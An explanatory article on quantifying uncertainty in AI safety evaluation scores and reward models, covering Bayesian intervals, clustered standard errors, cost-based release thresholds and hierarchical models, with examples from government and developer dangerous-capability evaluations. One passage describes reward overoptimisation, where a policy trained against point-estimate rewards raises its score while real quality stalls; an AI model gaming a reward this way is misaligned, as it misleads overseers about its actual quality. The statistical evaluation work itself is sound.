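# Uncertainty in AI safety evaluation scores and in reward models fitted to human feedback

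## What a single best estimate leaves out

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something harmful or succeeds at a dangerous task. An evaluator runs a language model on a set of prompts or tasks, and a person or program grades the outputs. The result is usually a percentage, such as harmful responses in 10% of runs. Developers and governments use these scores when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

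A reward model is a neural network used in training rather than testing. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person chooses, and adjust the network until its numbers fit the choices. They then train a language model to produce responses that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

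A safety score estimates a model's true rate of harmful responses from a limited number of runs, and a reward estimates how good a response is from some people's choices between pairs of responses. Neither quantity can be observed directly, yet both are commonly reported or used as a point estimate, the single best value. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Few of those benchmarks dealt with alignment, so the figure describes the field at large more than safety testing in particular. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also says that most evaluation reports give point estimates without any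 measure of uncertainty, but gives no count. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, describes the same habit in training.

### Two things to estimate

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times and gets 2 harmful responses. The point estimate of θ, the unknown probability that a run produces a harmful response, is then 2/20, or 10%.

For a reward model the unknowns are the rewards. Almost all reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

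P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gaps between rewards.

As in the 20-run example, if 20 people compare A with B and 2 of them choose B, the best estimate of the chance of choosing B is 10%. The reward gap that yields this chance is ln(9), or about 2.2 in A's favour. Real preference datasets contain a great many different pairs, seldom with 20 judgements on any one of them. One network with one set of weights is fitted to all the pairs, so fitting one comparison affects the rewards of other responses. But the rewards are still fitted to a finite set of choices, just as θ is fitted to a finite set of runs.

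### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, taken as a function of the unknown parameter. For 2 harmful responses in 20 independent runs, it is 190 × θ² × (1 − θ)^18, where θ is the true rate of harmful responses and 190 is the number of ways to place 2 harmful runs among 20. If the true rate were 10%, this exact result would occur 29% of the time. At a true rate of 5% it would occur 19% of the time, at 20% about 14%, and at 30% about 3%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ with the highest likelihood, here 10%. Reporting only "10%" omits the fact that a rate of 5% accounts for the data about two-thirds as well.

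Developers fit reward models the same way, choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This method works poorly when there is little data. If all 20 people had chosen A, the maximum-likelihood gap between A and B would be infinite, because a larger gap always makes a unanimous vote more probable.

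Bayesian methods keep the whole curve and combine it with a prior distribution, the probabilities given to each value of the parameter before anyone sees the data. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities after the data are in. For a rate between 0 and 1 the arithmetic is very easy if the prior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two settings, a and b:

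prior Beta(a, b) + h harmful and s harmless runs → posterior Beta(a + h, b + s)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Updating it on 2 harmful and 18 harmless runs gives the posterior Beta(3, 19). *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this update as one of two simple methods for a single score. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it separately to each prompt of a benchmark, including a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

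The mean of Beta(3, 19) is 3/22, or 13.6%. This is above 10% because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra runs, one harmful and one harmless. The peak of the posterior, called the maximum-posterior estimate, is still 10%, because under a uniform prior it always equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. Although a maximum-posterior estimate uses a prior, it is still a single number that doesn't show the posterior's spread.

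A different prior gives a different estimate. If an earlier version of the model produced 1 harmful response in 40 runs, adding those runs to the uniform prior makes it Beta(2, 40). The posterior becomes Beta(4, 58), with a peak at 5% and a mean of 6.5%. The software released with *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for scoring language models, accepts earlier results in this way. The evaluator has to judge whether the earlier version is a fair guide to the new one, and 20 new runs are too few to correct a bad judgement. If the earlier version was safer, including its results can make the new model look safer than it is.

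### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the parameter with 95% posterior probability, given the statistical model and the prior. For Beta(3, 19), cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a range of about 3% to 30%. The evaluator reported 10%, but the AI model could do harm once in thirty runs or nearly once in three. In the preference version of the example, the same range corresponds to a reward gap between 0.8 and 3.5.

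With 20 harmful responses in 200 runs, the point estimate is unchanged, but the posterior becomes Beta(21, 181). Its mean falls to 10.4%, and the interval narrows to about 7–15%. Ten times the data cuts the width to roughly a third because width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

A confidence interval looks like a credible interval but means something different. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so the 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, also runs from about 3% to 30% for 2 in 20. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read confidence intervals as credible intervals, a mistake that would do little harm here. It does more harm when the interval comes from the familiar "plus or minus" formula,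 which assumes a bell curve and fails on small samples.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. To measure it, Bowyer and colleagues simulate many datasets with known true rates and count how often each kind of interval, including credible intervals, contains the true rate. Calibration, the corresponding property of predicted probabilities, is their agreement with observed frequencies. If a calibrated reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred in each of a thousand pairs, people should choose it in about 700 of them. A model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated, for instance when its 95% predictions come true 75% of the time.

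Real safety scores can rest on fewer runs than the example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. The point estimates suggest that the success rate doubled. Uniform priors give credible intervals of about 11% to 61% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer. Overlap between intervals, which is considerable here, is a poor way to compare two rates. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests reporting the posterior probability that one rate exceeds the other. The probability that the newer version has the higher rate is about 90%, which is decent evidence of an improvement, but ten attempts per version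 are very weak evidence of how large it is.

### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcomes themselves, which remains no matter how much data an evaluator gathers. Even if an evaluator knew that a model's runs were harmful exactly 10% of the time, they couldn't say whether the next run would be harmful.

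*RewardUQ* gives the standard split of an outcome's total variance into two parts. The epistemic part is the variance of the outcome's expected value across the plausible parameters, and the aleatoric part is the average variance that remains once the parameter is fixed. For one further run under the Beta(3, 19) posterior, the epistemic part is 0.005 and the aleatoric part is 0.113, so chance accounts for about 96% of the total. That proportion is misleading for anyone planning a release, because chance averages out over many runs while an error in the estimated rate affects all of them. Over 1,000 further runs, the expected number of harmful responses is about 136, with a standard deviation of about 11 from chance alone and about 72 from uncertainty about the rate.

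With preferences, the split between epistemic uncertainty and randomness depends partly on what one assumes. In the usual Bradley-Terry setting, each response has one fixed reward and the sigmoid already accounts for randomness in people's choices, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers assume instead that the reward itself varies randomly around a mean. *RewardUQ* shows that averaging over that noise flattens the sigmoid, and that with enough noise every prediction ends up near 50%. A predicted preference of 55% can therefore mean that people are known to be divided over the two responses, or that the reward model has hardly any relevant data. More labels would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

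### Data that are not alike

The arithmetic so far treats runs as interchangeable, like tosses of one coin, but evaluation data are rarely that uniform. Tasks differ in difficulty and number, evaluators run the same task repeatedly, several models share a test, and graders and annotators disagree. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks for a total of 122 runs, an average of fewer than nine for each pairing of model and network. In the Mythos Preview evaluation, some of the older models had 15 runs on a small computing budget but only 5 on a large one.

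Suppose the 200 runs above were ten runs on each of 20 prompts, and the model did harm every time on 2 of the prompts and never on the other 18. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives an interval of 7% to 15%. But for predicting how the model behaves on new prompts, there are in effect only 20 observations, 2 of them harmful, so the interval should again be 3% to 30%.

If the question is only about those 20 prompts, the repeated runs estimate the rate very precisely, and even 7% to 15% is too wide. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions as separate targets. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized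 accuracy. An interval is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which of the two it is for.

Averages also hide important differences. Kher and colleagues compared two models on 80 prompts and found that a judge preferred each about half the time, which looks like a tie. But the first model had a better than 75% chance of winning on 23 prompts, and the second did on about 20 others. If the grader is inconsistent, it adds variation of its own, so θ describes the model and the grader together, and repeated runs alone cannot separate the two. Hierarchical models address some of these problems by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards a shared average.

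### Averaging over the posterior

A point estimate omits the width of the interval, and it can also give wrong answers to further questions. One such question is how likely another 50 runs of the example model are to all come out harmless, so that a second test would miss the problem. Using the best estimate of θ, 10%, gives 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Averaging the answer over every possible θ, weighted by posterior probability, gives 2.3%, more than four times as much, because the lower rates in the posterior make a clean test far more likely. With 20 harmful runs in 200, the two figures are 0.5% and 0.8%, so most of the gap disappears.

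The same is true of reward gaps. If the best estimate of a gap is 2, the formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer A. But if the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average prediction is 74%. The curve of the sigmoid causes this overconfidence, which grows with the uncertainty about the gap.

Kher and colleagues ran a small OpenAI model with web search on 27 questions. In a single run with randomness switched off, it answered 17 correctly. Taking that run at face value means assuming a 100% success rate on those 17 questions. Based on repeated runs with randomness on, the most probable number of questions with a true success rate above 90% was 6. Part of the drop comes from the high threshold, since a question that the model gets right 60% of the time often counts as a success in one run. Average accuracy is a fairer comparison. It was 63% in the single run and 54% in the repeated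 runs, and some of that difference may come from turning randomness on.

A single best estimate becomes more misleading when somebody optimises against it. Suppose ten responses are equally good, and their estimated rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will overstate the true reward by about 1.5 on average. With a hundred responses, the overstatement is about 2.5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces a bias that grows with the number of responses. Training a language model on a reward model involves searching over a very large number of responses, and a procedure that receives only point estimates treats a reward of 3 the same whether it is based on many comparisons or almost none. This is one cause of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality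 stalls or falls.

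## Error bars on one safety score, and decisions at a threshold

Pollsters report a margin of error as a fixed amount above and below an observed percentage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of Anthropic, adapted this method to language models, with adjustments for related questions and for comparisons between two models. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from an unseen population of similar questions, so his intervals describe performance across that population, not on the fixed test.

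The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). If an evaluator averages enough independent results, the errors in the average follow a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. The standard error is the standard deviation of that curve. For results that are all 0 or 1, with an observed rate p over n runs:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

With 20 harmful responses in 200 independent runs, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. When a grader gives partial credit, the sample variance of the scores replaces p(1 − p) in the standard error formula. Miller notes that the Llama 3 technical report used the formula for 0-or-1 scores even when scores were fractional, which tends to make intervals too wide.

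### Related questions, repeated runs and paired comparisons

Several questions about one passage of text, or several runs of one prompt, tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula above gives an interval that is too narrow. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different results from the same group, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation. In the earlier example of 20 prompts, where all ten runs of each prompt gave the same result, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the 200 runs. The clustered formula gives 6.7 points,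 the same as for 2 harmful runs in 20.

Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The ratio was only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, so evaluators have to calculate the correction rather than guess it from the test's format.

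Running each question several times does help, up to a point. With K runs on each of n questions, the variance of the average score is:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Miller considers a case in which the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

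Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to get rid of run-to-run variation. Doing so changes the model's behavior, so the score no longer describes the model that people will use. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between one-third and 100%, so that its true average is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to 75%.

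When two models take the same test, Miller recommends working with the difference between their scores on each question:

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

The two models' scores are usually positively correlated across the questions, since models tend to find the same questions hard, and this makes the paired standard error smaller than it would be for two separate tests. Suppose an old model and a new one each respond once to the same 200 harmful prompts. The old model complies with 30 and the new one with 20, including 18 that both comply with. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an improvement of 5 points with an interval from −1.5 to 11.5, so the new model might be no safer. The paired calculation also uses the fact that the models differed on only 14 prompts, with the new one doing better on 12 of them, and gives an interval from 1.4 to 8.6.

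Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under assumptions he calls reasonable, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between two models, at a 5% false-positive rate. With 60 questions, the smallest gap the evaluator could detect under the same assumptions is about 12 points. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have roughly 60 questions or fewer, so evaluators who use them can miss quite large changes between model versions.

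Even a very large test can leave a ranking uncertain. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library that implements most of these methods, to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, all of 1.3 points or less, were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas used an unpaired test because the individual answers weren't public. A paired test would probably have separated more of the models.

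### The objection from small samples

In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer and colleagues object to using this approach on small tests. They agree that evaluations need error bars and that the CLT works when a test has thousands of questions. But they point out that specialised tests, with expensive questions and expert labels, often have only tens or hundreds.

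The paper's coverage simulation drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets. At 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time, 1.5 times the expected 5%. Coverage was worse at smaller sizes.

The formula fails when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In both cases p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Ten correct answers out of ten would therefore give an interval that rules out any failure rate above zero. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. They also found intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%, which happens with 20 results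 when 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 answers are correct.

The example of 2 harmful responses in 20 runs is one of these cases. The table gives the 95% interval for it from five methods. The last column gives each method's coverage, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, for samples of 20 when the true rate is 10%.

| Method | Interval for 2 in 20 | Coverage at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
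| Normal approximation (CLT) | −3.1% to 23.1% | 88% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 25% | 88% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 3.0% to 30.4% | 96% |

The CLT interval includes negative rates of harm, which are impossible, but its upper end is the more serious problem for safety. It stops at 23%, while the Wilson and Beta intervals extend to 30%. An evaluator who used the CLT interval here would rule out rates that are quite plausible given the data.

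The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it handles the standard error better. The CLT formula calculates one standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method calculates a separate one for each possible true rate θ, and keeps θ in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of θ. In 20 runs, a true rate of 28% has a standard error of 10 points, so an observed 10% is within range and 28% stays in the interval. A true rate of 1% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so 10% is far out of range and 1% is excluded. The resulting interval is lopsided, as it should be near zero, and always stays between 0% and 100%.

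The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It contains every rate that a two-sided test would not reject, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but makes the interval wider than necessary. It is closely related to the Bayesian credible interval. For h harmful and s harmless runs, its lower limit is a quantile of Beta(h, s + 1) and its upper limit is a quantile of Beta(h + 1, s), whereas both limits of the credible interval are quantiles of Beta(h + 1, s + 1).

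The bootstrap draws 20 results at random, with replacement, from the 20 recorded, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. It can't account for outcomes missing from a small sample, and its interval also shrinks to zero width when all the results agree. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it did badly with few, so there is little reason to use it for a single pass rate.

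In this simple setting the Wilson interval does as well as the Bayesian one, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. Their main simulation slightly favors the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution it uses as its prior, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. They therefore repeated the simulation with models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, while keeping the prior uniform. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals, and the advantage was largest in small samples.

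The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when the data have more structure. In simulations with grouped questions, clustered CLT intervals still contained the true value too rarely in small samples. The example of 20 prompts with ten runs each shows why. Clustering correctly raises the standard error to 6.7 points, but the interval is again −3% to 23%, because the bell curve still fits 20 effective observations poorly. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. They generated the data from that same model, so the test shows how well it performs when its assumptions hold. They also report better small-sample coverage for Bayesian intervals in paired comparisons.

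With enough data, the choice of interval makes no practical difference. For 200 harmful responses in 2,000 independent runs, the CLT gives 8.7% to 11.3% and Wilson gives 8.8% to 11.4%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the CLT becomes safe, because it depends on the true rate and on how the questions are related. They argue that the better intervals take a line or two of code and do no worse on large samples, so an evaluator has no reason to check whether the CLT would have been good enough.

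### From an interval to a decision

An interval alone doesn't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a model as a concern once it answers 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Hardly anyone would hesitate over a score of 75%. But a model at 24.9% is not harmless if one at 25.1% is risky, and a point estimate doesn't help decide such close cases. Luettgau and colleagues criticise developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, for defining thresholds as single values, and call for decision criteria that use probabilities.

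Suppose a model solves 12 of 60 tasks on this benchmark. The point estimate is 20%, below the 25% threshold. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(13, 49), and its 95% credible interval runs from about 12% to 32%. Because this interval contains the threshold, a rule that waits for the whole interval to fall on one side gives no decision. It is more useful to calculate the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 25%, which is 21%.

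Whether one in five is too high depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Call it a missed crossing if the developer releases the model as safe and its true rate is above the threshold, and a false alarm if the developer adds safeguards or delays the release when the true rate is below. If p is now the probability that the model is above the threshold, the expected cost of doing nothing is p × (cost of a missed crossing). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is cheaper on average when:

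p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At 21% the developer should therefore act, even though the score itself was below the threshold. If the two mistakes were equally bad, p would have to exceed 50% to justify acting, so at 21% the developer could go ahead.

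Nobody can measure precisely how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, but using the rule doesn't require a precise ratio. With a 21% probability of a crossing, the decision changes to acting when a missed crossing is about 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 10 or 100 can still agree to act.

An evaluator can also work out the rule's consequences before running the test. With 60 tasks, a uniform prior and a cost ratio of ten, 11 solved tasks (18%) are enough to trigger action, well below the nominal 25%. With 600 tasks, the trigger rises to about 136 solved (23%), because less uncertainty calls for a smaller safety margin. With only ten tasks, a single success is enough, so a developer who finds that too strict has a good reason to pay for a larger test.

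Like the original policy, this calculation assigns the full penalty for a missed crossing to a true rate of 25.1% and none to 24.9%, though Luettgau and colleagues are surely right that the two are about equally worrying. A more realistic version would let the penalty rise gradually with the true rate and average it over the posterior. That requires more judgements about harm, which statistical methods cannot supply.

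Somebody therefore has to set the ratio between the harm of a missed crossing and the harm of a false alarm. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, through lost revenue and delay, and users who would have benefited from the model. A missed crossing largely harms people who had no part in the decision. A developer who sets the ratio alone has an obvious conflict of interest, so there is a good case for letting a regulator set it, or at least for publishing it before the results come in, since it's easy to find a ratio that permits the release once the results are known.

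The choice of prior can also change the decision. Suppose that an earlier version of the model solved 2 of 20 tasks, and the evaluator adds those results to the uniform prior. After the new model solves 12 of 60 tasks, the probability that its success rate exceeds 25% is 6.6%. This is below 1/11, so the rule now permits release without further safeguards. If the earlier version had solved 6 of 20, the same results from the new model would give a probability of 33%, and the rule would not permit release without further safeguards.

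Researchers disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform prior so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that informative priors are subjective. They argue that evaluators usually know something about how a model is likely to perform, and that it is better to state this openly than to pretend that every rate is equally plausible. For a release decision, it would be sensible to report the probability under several priors and say whether the decision depends on which one is used.

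### Thresholds in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show how one developer handles results near a threshold. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, defines two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the CB-1 level could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A model at the CB-2 level could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Both levels describe what a model could do in the world, so no benchmark score directly settles whether a model has reached them.

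Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 counts a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable. The model scored 0.802 and 0.872. The first score is only 0.002 above the threshold, yet the text gives no interval for it, even though Miller, writing at Anthropic, had recommended that evaluators report a standard error with every score. For comparison, 80 successes in 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks would have a Wilson interval from 71% to 87%. The virology scores are not simple counts of that kind, so their uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

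Anthropic also reports the highest score among several versions of the model saved during training, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This maximum is biased upward, which errs on the side of caution when testing whether a model might be dangerous. On two other biological tests, the company made eight attempts per model and plotted the individual runs, so readers can see the spread. But the criteria for those tests use only the average, comparing it with a fixed threshold such as the 75th percentile of human participants.

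The 0.802 probably made no difference to the release. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities. It "conservatively" treats Opus 5 as having them and applies the corresponding protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. As with the cost rule, the company accepts a possible false alarm to avoid missing a model that has crossed the threshold. Once the protections are in place, the exact probability matters much less, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for sometimes discussing a threshold only briefly.

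Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion for CB-2. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 to be less capable in biology than Mythos 5 and below the threshold, citing additional evidence of how it works on long projects. Part of that evidence was an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 did it once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other. The failures help show how the model gets stuck, but three runs provide very little evidence of how often it would. Anthropic notes that it has not run these experiments at scale.

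In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again assumes CB-1 capabilities and rules out CB-2, this time because of weaknesses in the model that include poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Specialists rated the model's usefulness for weapons development from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, while one chemist gave it 0 and two others rated it level with a knowledgeable expert. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out how much the CB-2 decision depends on such human-intensive evaluations. With a panel this small, the choice of experts could matter as much as sampling error in the automated scores.

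Anthropic seems to have moved away from strict numerical rules on purpose. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier system card, describes the February 2026 version of the policy as placing less emphasis on thresholds that rule a risk in or out, and more on an overall assessment. An overall assessment can include evidence that no benchmark captures, and it could still include a probability. Anthropic doesn't estimate the chance that the model has crossed CB-1 or CB-2 in either card's summary of chemical and biological risks, or say there how it weighs a missed crossing against a false alarm. A reader can't tell whether treating a model "conservatively" means adding protections at a 5% chance of danger or at 40%.

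## Combining results from unlike tasks and models

An overall assessment of a model has to combine results from tests that differ in subject, difficulty and size. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten families of hacking tasks. The model makes 20 attempts in each of the first eight families and succeeds 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10 times, respectively. The ninth family is so expensive to run that the evaluator stops after 4 attempts, all successful. The tenth is cheap, and the model succeeds in all 100 attempts.

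One option is to pool all the attempts. The model succeeded in 152 of 264, or 58%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. None of the ten families has an observed success rate in that range. The pooled rate also depends on how many attempts the evaluator happened to run in each family. Without the tenth family, whose attempts were cheap to run, it would be 32%.

Another option is to fit each family separately. The ninth family, with 4 attempts, and the tenth, with 100, then both score 100%. With a uniform prior, the credible interval is 48% to 99% for the ninth family and 96% to nearly 100% for the tenth. But fitting each family separately ignores the results from the other eight families, where the model usually failed.

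Partial pooling lies between estimating each task family separately and giving all families a single success rate. Each family has its own success rate, but the evaluator assumes the rates come from one shared distribution and estimates that distribution from all the families.

### The Beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model of this kind has two lines:

successes in family j ~ Binomial(attempts in family j, θⱼ)

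θⱼ ~ Beta(κm, κ(1 − m))

Here θⱼ is the family's true success rate, m is the shared mean, and κ is the concentration, which is higher when the families are more alike. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use this model to combine accuracy scores across tasks. For fixed m and κ, the Beta update from the single-score case still works, and the posterior mean for a family is:

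estimate = (κm + successes) / (κ + attempts)

The concentration therefore acts like that many extra attempts with a success rate equal to the shared mean. With a shared mean of 0.3, the overall rate in the eight ordinary families, and a concentration of 20, the shared distribution is Beta(6, 14), which puts 95% of families between about 13% and 51%. The ninth family has only 4 attempts, so its estimate moves most of the way to the shared mean, to (6 + 4)/(20 + 4), or 42%. The tenth has 100 attempts, so its estimate stays much closer to its own record, at (6 + 100)/(20 + 100), or 88%.

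| Successes | Alone | Merged | Pooled, concentration 20 | Pooled, concentration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 58% | 20% | 14% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 46% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 58% | 42% | 61% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 58% | 88% | 97% |

The 88% is a bad estimate. If the true rate were 88%, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be about 4 in a million. The error comes from the evaluator's assumed concentration of 20, which makes the distribution too narrow to fit the tenth family.

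A full Bayesian fit puts priors on the shared mean and the concentration, updates those priors using data from all the families, and averages each family's estimate over the values that remain plausible. A simpler version fixes the shared mean at 30% and allows only three concentrations (5, 20 and 80), each equally likely beforehand. Data from the first nine families change these probabilities to about 12%, 45% and 42%. The ninth family's estimate is 61% at a concentration of 5, 42% at 20 and 33% at 80, so the weighted average is 40%.

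Adding the tenth family moves almost all the probability to a concentration of 5, because a hundred successes are very improbable under the two higher concentrations. The tenth family's estimate is now 97%, and the ninth family's rises from 40% to 61% with no new attempts. One extreme family is evidence that families can differ a great deal, so every family's estimate is pulled less strongly toward the shared mean. In a real fit both settings vary continuously, so the shared mean would move as well.

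### Mixed models

Evaluation results usually have several kinds of group at once, because many models attempt the same questions, the questions belong to tasks, and evaluators repeat the test. A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) handles this by adding up terms on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(p) = μ + model + task + question + repeat

Here p is the chance that this model succeeds on this question, μ sets the overall level, and the other terms raise or lower p from that level. Terms of each kind usually come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, which the fit also estimates. A small standard deviation pulls the estimates for that kind of group close together, and a large one leaves them nearly independent.

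Suppose μ is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance of success. A strong model adds 1.0, which raises the chance to 54%. A hard task subtracts 1.5, which lowers it to 21%, and an easy question within that task adds 0.6, which raises it to 32%. The repeat term covers anything shared by all the answers in one pass through the test, such as a server setting. There is no separate term for the luck of a single answer because p is already a probability.

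As written, the equation assumes that a stronger model is stronger on every task by the same amount. It doesn't fit a model with one unusual skill, and such a skill is often what a safety evaluator is looking for. Adding a term for each combination of model and task fixes this. Luettgau and colleagues get the same effect in HiBayES by nesting the terms. Each model's domain scores come from a distribution centred on that model's overall level, and its subdomain scores come from a distribution centred on its score for that domain.

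The equation also makes NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy concrete. Benchmark accuracy is the average fitted probability over the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average over new questions drawn from the fitted distribution. If the typical question has a 30% chance of success and the question terms have a standard deviation of 2, average accuracy on new questions is about 37% rather than 30%, because the sigmoid is curved.

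No simple formula gives the posterior for such a model, so software draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from one set of parameter values, proposes a move to another, and accepts or rejects the move by a rule that makes it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. HiBayES uses a version that follows the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. By default it runs four separate chains, discards the first 2,000 steps of each, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The probability that a success rate exceeds 25% is the share of the kept samples in which it does.

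Luettgau and colleagues list the standard checks that the sampling worked. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1.00. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give as much information as the chain's correlated ones. The run should also produce few or no divergences, which are warnings that the sampler failed to follow the posterior in some region. Hierarchical models are prone to divergences, and a common fix is to sample standardised group terms and then multiply them by the between-group spread.

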